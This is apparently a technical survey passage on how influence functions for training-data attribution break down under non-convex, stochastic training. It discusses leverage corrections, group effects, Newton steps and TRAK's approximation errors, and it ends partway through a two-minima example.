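# Approximation errors of influence functions in non-convex, stochastic training

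## Influence functions and the assumptions behind them

An influence function is a formula that estimates how a trained model would change if one example had been missing from its training data. It uses only the trained model and some derivatives of the model's errors on the data, without retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small regression problems where a single odd observation could distort the fit. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to modern machine learning. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) cites later uses on language models with 52 billion parameters and on diffusion models.

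The derivation of influence functions assumes that training reaches the minimum of a smooth, convex loss with only one minimum. The loss of a large neural network has many minima, training usually stops before reaching any of them, and the order of the training examples affects where it stops. Each of these differences invalidates a specific step in the derivation.

### Training and retraining

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, which form a long vector $\theta$. The loss $\ell(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on an example $z$. For a classifier it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The training loss, or empirical risk, is the average over the $N$ training examples:

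$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(z_i,\theta).$$

Training is a search for parameters that make $J$ small.

The gradient $\nabla J(\theta)$ is the vector of slopes of the training loss, one for each parameter, and it is zero at any minimum. The Hessian, $H=\nabla^2 J(\theta)$, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move, and so how sharply the loss curves. A small step away from the minimum raises the loss a lot in a direction of high curvature, while the parameters can move far in a flat direction with almost no change in the loss. A model with $p$ parameters has a $p$-by-$p$ Hessian, which is too large to store, let alone invert, when $p$ is in the millions.

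Neural networks get their parameters from stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a relative of it such as Adam. At each step the algorithm takes a small batch $\mathcal B_t$ of $B$ examples (a minibatch), averages their gradients, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta_t}{B}\sum_{z\in\mathcal B_t}\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. The starting point is random, and so, as a rule, is the allocation of examples to minibatches. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, therefore write the final parameters as a function of the dataset, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data) and the random choices. In the classical theory of influence they are a function of the dataset alone.

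Training-data attribution is the attempt to work out how much each training example contributed to something the model does, typically its loss on a chosen test example. The usual reference point is leave-one-out retraining: delete $z_k$ from the dataset $\mathcal D$, train again, and compare. If $\theta^*(\mathcal D)$ stands for the parameters that training on $\mathcal D$ produces, the leave-one-out score is

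$$\mathrm{LOO}(z_k)=\ell\big(z_{\text{test}},\theta^*(\mathcal D\setminus z_k)\big)-\ell\big(z_{\text{test}},\theta^*(\mathcal D)\big).$$

A positive score means that the model does worse on the test example without $z_k$, so $z_k$ was helping. Scoring every training example requires retraining the model $N$ times, which would have been 55,000 times for the handwritten-digit dataset that Koh and Liang used.

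### The derivation

The way around retraining is to make the removal gradual. Each example carries a weight of $1/N$ in the average $J$. Take an amount $\epsilon$ of that weight away from $z_k$ and let training find the new minimum:

$$r(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\; J(\theta)-\epsilon\,\ell(z_k,\theta).$$

This is the response function as defined in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022). At $\epsilon=0$ it returns the original parameters $\theta^*$. At $\epsilon=1/N$ the example is removed from the objective. The remaining sum over $N-1$ examples is still divided by $N$ rather than $N-1$, but this constant factor does not change where the minimum is. Leave-one-out retraining measures the change from $r(0)$ to $r(1/N)$.

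Writing $r(\epsilon)$ as a function assumes that the loss has **a unique minimum**. If two points both minimized the loss, "the trained parameters" could refer to either. Koh and Liang ensure uniqueness by assuming the training loss is strictly convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph lies above the graph. Bae, Ng and colleagues assume strong convexity, which means the curvature never drops below some fixed positive value.

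At the minimum the gradient of the reweighted loss is zero:

$$\nabla J(r(\epsilon))-\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z_k,r(\epsilon))=0.$$

The derivation requires training to reach the minimum, where the gradient is zero. If training stops early, some gradient remains, so the equation that sets the gradient to zero is false even at $\epsilon=0$, before any training example is reweighted.

Since the equation holds for every small $\epsilon$, one can differentiate both sides with respect to $\epsilon$. That takes **smoothness**: the loss needs two continuous derivatives in the parameters. The chain rule gives

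$$\big[\nabla^2J(r(\epsilon))-\epsilon\,\nabla^2\ell(z_k,r(\epsilon))\big]\,r'(\epsilon)-\nabla\ell(z_k,r(\epsilon))=0,$$

and at $\epsilon=0$ this collapses to $H\,r'(0)=\nabla\ell(z_k,\theta^*)$. At the minimum the gradients of all the examples cancel. Weaken one of them and the balance tips, and the parameters shift until the curvature of the loss has made up the difference.

Solving for the shift requires **an invertible Hessian**:

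$$r'(0)=H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_k,\theta^*).$$

The Implicit Function Theorem justifies this step. As Mlodozeniec and colleagues state it, if the loss is twice continuously differentiable and its Hessian is invertible at a point where the gradient is zero, then a differentiable $r$ exists for $\epsilon$ near zero and has exactly this derivative.

A unique minimum does not guarantee an invertible Hessian. Koh and Liang's appendix conflates the two conditions when it treats strict convexity as equivalent to a positive definite Hessian (one with positive curvature in every direction). The function $\theta^4/4$ is strictly convex, but its curvature is zero at its only minimum, $\theta=0$. Subtracting $\epsilon\theta$ moves the minimum to $\epsilon^{1/3}$, whose slope at $\epsilon=0$ is infinite, so no first-order estimate exists. Strong convexity rules this case out.

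Everything so far is exact. The approximation comes in with the next line, which extends the slope at $\epsilon=0$ in a straight line all the way to $\epsilon=1/N$:

$$r(1/N)\approx\theta^*+\frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_k,\theta^*).$$

This assumes **a small perturbation**, small enough that the response function has not bent noticeably on the way. The chain rule then carries the parameter change over to the test loss, with a second straight-line approximation:

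$$\ell\big(z_{\text{test}},r(1/N)\big)-\ell\big(z_{\text{test}},\theta^*\big)\approx\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}},\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_k,\theta^*).$$

The right-hand side is the influence estimate. It combines the gradient of the loss on the test example, the inverse Hessian, and the gradient of the loss on the training example, all evaluated at the final parameters.

A simple case to check by hand is fitting a single number $\theta$ to ten measurements $x_i$ with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-x_i)^2$. The average loss is minimized at the mean of the measurements, and its Hessian is 1. If the mean is 5 and one measurement is 14, the formula predicts that dropping that measurement changes $\theta$ by $(5-14)/10=-0.9$. The true change is $-1$, since the other nine average 4. All the other assumptions hold here, so the 10% error comes entirely from treating $1/10$ as a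 small number. With $N$ measurements, the relative error would be $1/N$.

The sign and scale of influence scores differ between papers. Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of adding weight to an example, and Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that this flips the sign. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, follow that convention and take a positive score to mean that a training example is harmful, whereas here it means the example is helpful. Many authors also drop the factor $1/N$, which doesn't affect rankings but matters when estimating the size of the change.

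The inverse Hessian takes the most computation of any part of the formula, but leaving it out can give training examples the wrong sign of influence. Koh and Liang left $H^{-1}$ out for a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities) that separates images of the digits 1 and 7. For a test image of a 7, every training image of a 7 then came out as helpful and every image of a 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so no two images can have a negative inner product. In fact, many of the training images that hurt the prediction were 7s. The inverse Hessian accounts for how sharply the loss on the rest of the data rises when the parameters move in a given direction, so a training gradient that points where the data vary little gets a larger influence.

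### How much of this neural networks satisfy

Influence functions don't require the whole loss surface to be convex, although Mlodozeniec and colleagues call the belief that they do a prevalent misconception. The same derivation holds at a strict local minimum with an invertible Hessian, where it gives the movement of that minimum. For example, the function $(\theta^2-1)^2$ has two minima, at $-1$ and $1$, each with a curvature of 8, and the formula works at either one. But it may not predict the result of retraining from scratch, because a new run may settle at the other minimum.

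Real networks often fail to meet even the weaker, local conditions. Sindlinger and colleagues, who rederive influence functions for language models, note that these models' loss surfaces are often singular (flat in some direction, so that $H$ has no inverse) or negatively curved, and that developers rarely train the models to convergence. The standard fix is damping, which adds a positive constant to the Hessian's diagonal so that an inverse exists. But damping also moves the target away from leave-one-out retraining. Partly for that reason, Bae and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the estimates instead approximate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

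Smoothness gets less attention than the other conditions, though common network components violate it. The rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through, has a kink at zero. Koh and Liang tested a similar kink in a linear support vector machine, a classifier whose "hinge" loss falls in a straight line and then turns flat. They set the derivatives at the hinge to zero and compared the influence formula's predictions with leave-one-out retraining for the 100 most influential examples. The formula considerably overestimated the changes, because the second derivative is zero on a straight segment and so doesn't reflect how close an example is to the bend. In this linear model, a simple fix was to round the hinge slightly for the influence calculation only. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was then 0.95, and it was still 0.91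 with a much rounder hinge.

### Why the formula contains no order

The derivation also brings in a property it doesn't state, permutation invariance, which means that shuffling the dataset never changes the result of training. Suppose the algorithm returns the unique minimizer of $\sum_i\ell(z_i,\theta)$. Shuffling the examples only reorders the terms of the sum, so the algorithm returns the same parameters. The same is true with $z_k$ deleted, whatever its position in the dataset, so the leave-one-out score doesn't depend on order either. Neither does the influence estimate, because $\theta^*$ and $H$ come from sums over the data and the gradient of $z_k$ depends only on $z_k$ and $\theta^*$.

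Training is guaranteed to end at the same parameters for every order of the examples only if the loss has a single minimum and training reaches it. If there are several minima, the order can determine which one training reaches, and if training stops short of a single minimum, the order can determine where it stops. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, accordingly say that the assumption holds for strongly convex losses trained to convergence. For example, minibatch SGD on a regularized logistic regression takes a different path for every shuffle, but every path ends at the same point if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

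Wang and colleagues observe that influence functions give the same score to two copies of an example, even if one appears near the start of the training data and the other near the end. This is correct under permutation invariance, where the order of the examples does not affect the result of training. When order does matter, the two copies can have different effects, and a more accurate inverse Hessian will not help because the formula has no input that distinguishes the copies.

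### Koh and Liang's tests against retraining

The first evidence in favor of using influence functions in machine learning came from MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Koh and Liang began with a model that meets every assumption: a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters and a penalty on large parameters, trained on 55,000 images with L-BFGS, an optimizer that uses approximate curvature to find the minimum. They picked a test image that the model got wrong and took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. They then retrained the model without each of these images in turn and plotted the actual change in test loss against the predicted change. They wrote that the two "matched closely", but gave no correlation coefficient in the text. The pattern held for other test images. A randomized approximation to the inverse Hessian, which needed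 less computation, was also accurate.

Their second model was a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, which they trained on a tenth of MNIST to limit the compute needed for repeated retraining. It had not converged after 500,000 steps with minibatches of 500, since a further 500,000 full-batch steps lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01. For the 100 training images with the most influence, predicted and actual changes in test loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86.

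The correlation of 0.86 did a lot to establish the method, and it is impressive for a network with a non-convex loss that had not converged. But Koh and Liang "retrained" after deleting each image by continuing from the already trained parameters for 30,000 steps (a warm start), rather than starting again from the original initialization (a cold start). The choice makes no difference for logistic regression, where both lead to the same minimum, but it matters for a network. A warm start begins in the valley where the formula was computed and tends to stay there, so the experiment mostly did not test whether a fresh run would have ended up somewhere else. The correlation is therefore evidence about how a trained network responds locally to losing an example, but it provides little evidence about what the network would have been like if the example had never been in the data.

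Other features of the set-up also favoured agreement. The network used tanh between its layers, a smooth function with no kinks. The 100 images came from the extreme end of the influence ranking, where the signal is strongest, and the result does not extend automatically to the thousands of images in the middle. Training was also unfinished, so thirty thousand more steps would have changed the network even with no image removed. In their appendix, Koh and Liang address this by considering a single Newton step, a jump to the minimum of the local quadratic approximation. From unfinished parameters, that step splits approximately into a part due to the leftover gradient, which is the same whichever example is removed, and a part that the influence formula captures. The common shift would not show in the reported correlation, because adding a constant to all the values does not change a correlation.

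### What the agreement measures can miss

Let $a_k$ be the predicted change for example $k$ and $b_k$ the actual one, with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$. The **Pearson correlation** is

$$\rho=\frac{\sum_k(a_k-\bar a)(b_k-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_k(a_k-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k(b_k-\bar b)^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation runs from $-1$ to $1$ and measures how closely the points in a scatter plot follow a straight line. Any upward-sloping line gives a correlation of 1, so an estimator that overstates every effect tenfold still gets the highest score. The coefficient is also sensitive to extreme points, so a few examples with very large effects can produce a high value even when the other points show no pattern.

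The **Spearman correlation** is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks, with the smallest value replaced by 1, the next by 2 and so on. A single huge value therefore affects the score only through its rank. The score retains even less information about size than the Pearson correlation does, because any increasing transformation of the predictions leaves it unchanged. This hardly matters for finding the ten most harmful images in a dataset, but the score can't be used to judge whether deleting them would lower the test loss by 0.1 or by 0.001.

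Both coefficients need actual changes to compare with, and for one deleted example in a large network those changes are small and expensive to measure. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed working with large groups instead. Their **linear datamodeling score (LDS)** takes these steps:

1. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, each containing a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of it.
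2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the test example.
3. Predict each output, up to a constant, by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset, $\sum_{z_i\in S_j}\tau_i$, where $\tau_i$ estimates the effect of including $z_i$.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the $m$ predictions and the $m$ recorded outputs, and average over test examples.

Adding up scores assumes that the effects of examples do not interact. This adds no assumption to influence functions, as Park and colleagues note, because a first-order approximation in the example weights is already additive. Because training is random, later users average the outputs of several runs on each subset. In their 2024 paper, Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets and retrained on each one between 5 and 100 times.

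The LDS is now the standard metric, but it measures something rather different from what Koh and Liang tested. With $\alpha=0.5$ and 50,000 training examples, each subset leaves out 25,000 examples, which is a large perturbation. Each prediction sums thousands of scores, so errors on single examples can cancel. An estimator could therefore score fairly well by capturing broad patterns, such as which classes of image help which others, while ranking individual examples badly. The recorded outputs are also averaged over training runs that each start from scratch, so the LDS concerns the average behaviour of models trained on a subset, whereas Koh and Liang tested one particular trained model.

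LDS values also depend on the budget behind them. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, analyse a version of the score that uses Pearson correlation. If $\lambda$ is the variance of the outputs between runs on the same subset, divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset, then with $R$ runs per subset the expected score shrinks from its noise-free value $\rho$ to

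$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

They found a median $\lambda$ of 3.43 for a small image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset. At that ratio, a perfect estimator would score about 0.77 with five runs per subset and about 0.48 with one. For a BERT language model on a question-answering task, $\lambda$ was only 0.19, and using five runs would lower the same estimator's score by about 2%. The ordinary Spearman version shrinks similarly, and using few subsets also biases it towards zero. On CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues needed 96 subsets without correcting for that bias to match the accuracy they got from 32 with the correction. A low LDS can therefore result from a poor estimator or too few retrainings, and scores from two papers are comparable only if they are based on similar numbers of both runs and subsets, or are corrected for the difference.

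## Linearization error when the minimum is well defined

Even when every condition in the derivation holds and retraining reaches the new minimum, the influence estimate differs from the true change because it approximates a curved response function with a straight line. This difference is the linearization error, and in linear regression it has an exact formula.

### Leverage in linear regression

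In least-squares regression, each example has a vector $x_i$ of $p$ features and a numerical target $y_i$. The model predicts $x_i^{\top}\theta$, and its loss is half the squared error. Let $A=\sum_i x_ix_i^{\top}$, which is $N$ times the Hessian, and let $e_k=x_k^{\top}\theta^*-y_k$ be the trained model's error on example $k$. The gradient of the loss on that example is $x_ke_k$, so the influence formula predicts that removing the example moves the parameters by $A^{-1}x_ke_k$.

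To find the exact movement, take away a fraction $t$ of the example's weight. This weakens the example's pull on the parameters and also subtracts part of its contribution to the curvature. The minimum shifts by

$$(A-t\,x_kx_k^{\top})^{-1}\,t\,x_ke_k=\frac{t}{1-t\,h_k}\,A^{-1}x_ke_k,\qquad h_k=x_k^{\top}A^{-1}x_k.$$

At $t=1$ the example is fully removed, and the exact change is the influence estimate divided by $1-h_k$. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out that statisticians have known this formula since the 1970s, as part of its argument against the common view that influence functions are accurate for linear models.

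The example's leverage, $h_k$, is how much the model's prediction for $x_k$ changes when the label $y_k$ changes by one unit. It lies between 0 and 1. An example with unusual features has high leverage because few other examples constrain the fit near it. The influence estimate is half the true change when $h_k=0.5$ and a tenth of it when $h_k=0.9$.

In the second case, the response function is clearly curved. Removing the first half of the example's weight moves the parameters by 0.91 times the influence estimate, whereas a straight line would give 0.5. Removing the second half moves them by a further 9.09 times the estimate. As the example loses weight, the loss gets flatter in the direction the parameters are moving, but the influence formula uses the full dataset's curvature throughout.

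The same formula explains the 10% error in the earlier example of averaging ten measurements, where every measurement has leverage $1/10$.

In unregularized regression, the examples' leverages sum to $p$, so their mean is $p/N$. A regression with 20 parameters and 1,000 examples has a mean leverage of 0.02, and the typical estimate is about 2% too small. With 500 parameters and the same data, the mean leverage is 0.5. Whether removing one example is a small perturbation therefore depends on the number of parameters as well as the number of examples.

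If all examples had the same leverage, the estimates would be too small by the same factor, so their ranking would be correct. Unequal leverage can make the ranking wrong. An example with an estimate of 1.0 and a leverage of 0.1 has a true effect of 1.11, while one with an estimate of 0.6 and a leverage of 0.6 has a true effect of 1.5. Hu and colleagues prove that whenever two examples differ in leverage, there are labels and a test point for which the influence formula fails to identify the most influential example. This is a problem when using the formula to look for outliers, which often have high leverage.

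*Newfluence* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from least squares to a class of regularized convex models that includes logistic regression. The analysis assumes Gaussian features and lets the numbers of parameters and examples grow at a fixed ratio. In that limit, the influence estimate is $1-h_k$ times the true change in test loss, plus a smaller error, where $h_k$ now also includes the curvature of the loss at example $k$.

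They checked this on simulated logistic regressions with twice as many parameters as examples, where a penalty on large parameters kept the minimum unique. They compared the estimated and true rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. With a weak penalty, $\tau$ was 0.88 for influence functions and at least 0.99 after a correction for leverage. With a strong penalty, both rankings were perfect. The mean leverage works out at about 0.69 with the weak penalty and 0.05 with the strong one. So under the weak penalty, a typical influence function estimate was about a third of the true effect, even though influence functions put 94% of pairs in the right order.

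### Adding up estimates for a group

People usually estimate the effect of removing a set $T$ of examples by adding up the single-example estimates, as the first-order approximation allows. The same inverse Hessian works for every group, and sorting these estimates gives the group with the largest predicted effect. Economists have used this method to check whether dropping a few observations would overturn a study's conclusion.

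The exact change in least squares, from Hu and colleagues, is

$$A^{-1}X_T^{\top}(I-M)^{-1}e_T,$$

where the rows of $X_T$ are the feature vectors of the removed examples, $e_T$ lists the model's errors on them, and $M=X_TA^{-1}X_T^{\top}$. The diagonal of $M$ holds the leverages. The other entries, $x_i^{\top}A^{-1}x_j$, are cross-leverages, which measure how much the label of one example affects the prediction for another. Replacing $(I-M)^{-1}$ with the identity matrix gives the sum of influence estimates. Keeping only the diagonal of $M$ gives the sum of the true single-example effects, and even that sum can be badly wrong.

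For example, suppose the training set contains ten identical copies of an example, each with leverage $h_k = 0.09$. Removing one copy changes little because the other nine still constrain the fit, and the influence estimate for it is only 9% too small. The exact effect of removing all $c$ copies is the summed influence estimate divided by $1-ch_k$. With ten copies the divisor is 0.1, so the sum is only a tenth of the exact effect. Adding up the exact single-example effects is hardly better, since removing all ten copies moves the parameters 91 times as far as removing one. Hu and colleagues call this amplification and expect it for clusters of similar examples as well as exact copies.

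Effects can also cancel. Suppose two examples have equal errors, a leverage of 0.5 each and a cross-leverage of $-0.4$. If removing the first alone would raise a test prediction by 2 and removing the second alone would raise it by 0.2, removing both would raise it by only about 1.2. A search that picks the examples with the largest individual effects would add the second example to the group and reduce the group's effect.

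Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to Worst-Case Data Dropping*, found failures of this sort in regressions with a single feature and an intercept. One of their test cases has a point with extremely high leverage and a small error, and another has a small clump of points far from the rest. A simple greedy procedure passed all their accuracy tests. It removes one example, recomputes the scores for the rest, and repeats, so it loses the advantage of computing everything once. Hu and colleagues also recommend this kind of greedy search.

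### Groups in real datasets

Influence functions were more accurate on real data than on these constructions. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained regularized logistic regressions on five datasets, covering hospital readmissions, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, and retrained without each group. To make the effects hard to estimate, they chose groups whose examples were likely to affect the model in similar ways, such as clusters of similar examples or examples with large influence on the same test point. They also included random groups for comparison.

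The Spearman correlation between summed estimates and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, whether the effect was the change in a test prediction, in the test loss or in the loss on the removed examples. The estimates were often far off in size, and they were consistently too small except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. On a sixth dataset, in which each group was the work of one crowdworker, the correlations were between 0.77 and 0.86.

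These correlations support using summed influence to rank groups, but they are probably weaker evidence than they appear. The largest groups had a hundred times as many examples as the smallest, and larger groups tend to have both larger effects and larger estimates. This raises the rank correlation even if the estimates are poor at comparing groups of equal size. Koh and colleagues also said they had no general explanation for the agreement, and they constructed synthetic data on which summed influence was uncorrelated with a more accurate estimate of the effect or had the opposite sign.

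### Newton steps and rescaled influence functions

The more accurate estimate was a single Newton step from the trained parameters, using the loss on the remaining data:

$$\Delta_{\text{Newton}}=\Big(\sum_{i\notin T}\nabla^2\ell(z_i,\theta^*)\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i\in T}\nabla\ell(z_i,\theta^*).$$

The Newton step differs from the summed influence estimate only in that its Hessian leaves out the removed examples. It is exact for least squares, but for other losses it also has an error, because the curvature changes as the parameters move.

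The linearization error has two sources. The influence estimate uses a Hessian that still includes the removed examples, and the Newton step ignores changes in curvature as the parameters move. Koh and colleagues found that the Newton step was very accurate on most of their datasets, so nearly all of the error on those datasets came from the outdated Hessian. But the Newton step requires a new inverse Hessian for every group, and its estimate for a group is no longer the sum of the estimates for the individual examples.

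Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, proposed a compromise, which is to take a Newton step for each example separately and add up the results. In logistic regression this amounts to dividing each influence estimate by $1-h_k$, with

$$h_k=\hat y_k(1-\hat y_k)\,x_k^{\top}\Big(\sum_i\nabla^2\ell(z_i,\theta^*)\Big)^{-1}x_k,$$

where $\hat y_k$ is the predicted probability for example $k$. The extra computation is negligible.

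The tests compared rescaled and ordinary influence estimates on logistic regressions trained on the outputs of frozen neural networks or, for a spam dataset, on word counts. The five datasets in the main comparison had between 1,600 and 9,600 examples and between 512 and 3,294 features, and the removed groups made up between 0.1% and 5% of the training set. The results are presented as scatter plots without summary error figures. In nearly all of them, the rescaled estimates lie close to the line of perfect agreement, while the ordinary estimates understate the size of the effect. On a dataset of natural and artificial sounds, with 1,600 clips and 512 features, the rescaled estimates were visibly off as well.

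On one of the datasets, 9,600 images of cats and dogs with 2,048 features, a larger influence estimate also didn't reliably mean a larger actual effect, unlike in the experiments by Koh and colleagues. The relation between the two depended on how Rubinstein and Hopkins had chosen the group. The rescaled estimates stayed accurate. Since the mean leverage is at most 0.21 here, the failure suggests that leverage varied widely between groups. Similar leverage across most examples could explain the earlier successes, because influence estimates would then be roughly proportional to the true effects, though too small since $1/(1-h_k)$ is always greater than 1.

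In two further experiments, Rubinstein and Hopkins tested how the error changes with dataset size and regularization. On film reviews with 512 features, the ordinary and rescaled estimates agreed when there were many more reviews than features, but the ordinary estimates became less accurate as the dataset shrank. On the photographs of dogs and fish, with 2,048 features and only 1,800 training images, the ordinary estimates became accurate only under strong regularization.

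Rescaling corrects for each example's own leverage but ignores cross-leverage. For the ten copies above, it raises the estimate from 10% of the true effect to about 11%. The error bound in *Rescaled Influence Functions* therefore assumes that different examples affect mostly different directions in parameter space. For random Gaussian data, an informal calculation from the bound suggests that rescaled estimates stay close to the Newton step if the number of removed examples is well below $N/\sqrt p$, which is 200 for 10,000 examples and 2,500 parameters.

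### How the error grows with parameters and removals

Older error bounds were too loose to explain why Newton steps do so much better than influence functions. For example, Koh and colleagues' bound on the Newton step's error grows with the inverse cube of the smallest curvature. The bound becomes enormous when only a tiny regularization penalty guarantees that curvature, as can happen in practice.

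In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) assume that the loss on the remaining data is strongly convex only near the end of the Newton step. If the Hessian of that loss also changes little along the step, a local minimum must lie close to the endpoint. If the loss is convex everywhere, that minimum is the result of retraining.

They then worked out how the errors scale for unregularized logistic regression with Gaussian features. Their results also cover a doubly rescaled influence function, which multiplies the rescaled estimate by $N/(N-s)$ when $s$ examples are removed. The entries below are distances between parameter vectors, multiplied by $N^2$, with constants and logarithmic factors omitted.

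| Distance between | Random group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step and retraining | $sp$ | $sp+s^2$ |
| Influence estimate and Newton step | $s^{3/2}p^{1/2}+s^{1/2}p^{3/2}$ | $s^2+s^{1/2}p^{3/2}$ |
| Doubly rescaled estimate and Newton step | at most $sp$ | at most $sp+s^2$ |

The bounds in the first two rows are tight up to the omitted factors. For a single removed example, the influence error is about $\sqrt p$ times the Newton error, or 10 times for a model with 100 parameters. For the worst group, the Newton method's advantage disappears once $s$ is as large as $p$, and both errors then grow as $s^2$.

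Removing $s$ random examples moves the parameters by about $\sqrt{sp}/N$ in this setting. Dividing the error formulas for random groups by this shift gives a relative error of about $(s+p)/N$ for the influence estimate and $\sqrt{sp}/N$ for the Newton step. In the influence estimate's error, $p/N$ is the mean leverage and $s/N$ is the fraction of the data removed. The $s/N$ term arises because removing a random tenth of the data lowers the curvature by about a tenth in every direction. Rescaling by leverage corrects for the $p/N$ term, and the extra factor of $N/(N-s)$ corrects for the $s/N$ term.

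The proofs require both $s$ and $p$ to be much smaller than $\sqrt N$, so with a million examples they cover only models with far fewer than a thousand parameters. Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that the scaling for random groups holds until $s$ or $p$ is a constant fraction of $N$. Their simulation gives this some support, since it used 65,536 examples and 512 parameters, which is twice $\sqrt N$. The Newton step and the doubly rescaled estimate were still substantially more accurate than the other two, as they were on film reviews. However, Gaussian data contain no clusters of near-duplicates, so real datasets could contain groups more extreme than the worst one in this analysis.

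### What TRAK computes, and its errors

TRAK, the attribution method that Park and colleagues introduced together with the linear datamodeling score, applies these regression formulas to neural networks. It linearizes the network's output $f(x;\theta)$ around the trained parameters $\theta^*$, so the gradient $g_i=\nabla f(x_i;\theta^*)$ takes the place of the feature vector $x_i$ and training becomes a convex problem, such as logistic regression.

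Because these gradients have as many entries as the network has parameters, TRAK multiplies them by a random matrix to get much shorter vectors $\phi_i$ of length $q$. Finally, it applies the leave-one-out formula for regression:

$$\tau_k=\frac{\dot\ell_k\,\phi_{\text{test}}^{\top}Q^{-1}\phi_k}{1-\ddot\ell_k\,\phi_k^{\top}Q^{-1}\phi_k},\qquad Q=\sum_i\ddot\ell_i\,\phi_i\phi_i^{\top}.$$

Here $\dot\ell_i$ and $\ddot\ell_i$ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the model's output on example $i$. The denominator is one minus the leverage. Park and colleagues found that dropping the denominator and the weights $\ddot\ell_i$ in $Q$ had little effect on performance. TRAK also averages over several trained models and shrinks small scores towards zero.

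Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, analysed the error from each of TRAK's three main steps. They compared TRAK with the true change in the model's output after deleting one training example, in two extreme cases. In the first, the test example is the deleted example, and in the second, it is independent of the training data. The true influence is of order $b^2/N$ in the first case and at most of order $b/N$ in the second, where $b$ is the length of the true parameter vector, which is large in a model with many parameters.

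In both cases, their bound on the error from linearizing the model is of the same order as the influence itself. The influence formula uses a different linear approximation, in the weight of an example. TRAK's first step drops the second derivatives of the network's output, which changes the curvature around the minimum but not its location. The error from the leave-one-out formula is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt N$. So, with a correction for leverage, extrapolating in the example weight adds little error compared with treating the network as linear, which can be a major problem.

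An error as large as the influence can scramble the exact ranking of examples, but it doesn't have to. If the model is already linear, the error from this step is zero. The two cases also differ by a factor of $b$ both before and after linearization, so TRAK can still separate examples with large influence from those with very little.

Random projection can destroy that separation because it shrinks the small influences less than the large ones, multiplying the large ones by about $q/p$ and the small ones by about $\sqrt{q/p}$. The two stay separate only if $q$ is much larger than $p/b^2$.

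Tong and colleagues simulated a three-class problem with 200 parameters to see how much each step matters. They divided the 5th percentile of influence sizes in the first case by the 95th percentile in the second, so a ratio above 1 means little overlap. The ratio was 1.66 for true influence. Linearization lowered it to 1.49, and the leave-one-out formula did not change it further. Projection lowered it to 1.11 at half the original dimension and to 0.42 at a tenth.

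The linearized influences were also too large, with percentiles 60% to 80% higher than those of the true influences, whereas ignoring leverage makes estimates too small. They were still closely correlated with the true values, so projection caused most of the ranking error in this simulation. Experiments on CIFAR-10 images gave similar results.

The main theorems apply only to models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes many neural networks. For larger models, Tong and colleagues offer only a preliminary analysis with added regularization. They also assume that the loss is strongly convex in the model's output, that the Hessian is well-conditioned near the trained parameters, and that the labels come from a model of the same form as the one being trained. Networks with one hidden layer and a suitably smooth activation can satisfy the conditions on the model. Even for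 these networks, the theory compares the global minima of the loss before and after data deletion, so it assumes that training finds both.

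## Non-convex losses: several minima and unreliable curvature

When a loss has several minima, removing an example can shift the minimum that training found, eliminate it, or lead a new run to settle in a different one. Flat directions and negative curvature also cause problems for the influence formula, and the standard fixes change its result.

### A loss with two minima

Suppose a model has a single parameter $t$ and the training loss $J(t)=(t^2-1)^2/4$, which has minima at $-1$ and $1$ and a local maximum at 0. Suppose also that training ended at $t=1$ and that removing a certain example adds the term $ct$ to the loss. The curvature at $t=1$ is 2, so the influence function predicts that the parameter moves to $1-c/2$. The true new minimum solves $t^3-t+c=0$.

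| Tilt $c$ | Influence estimate | Where descent from $t=1$ ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | $-1.16$ |

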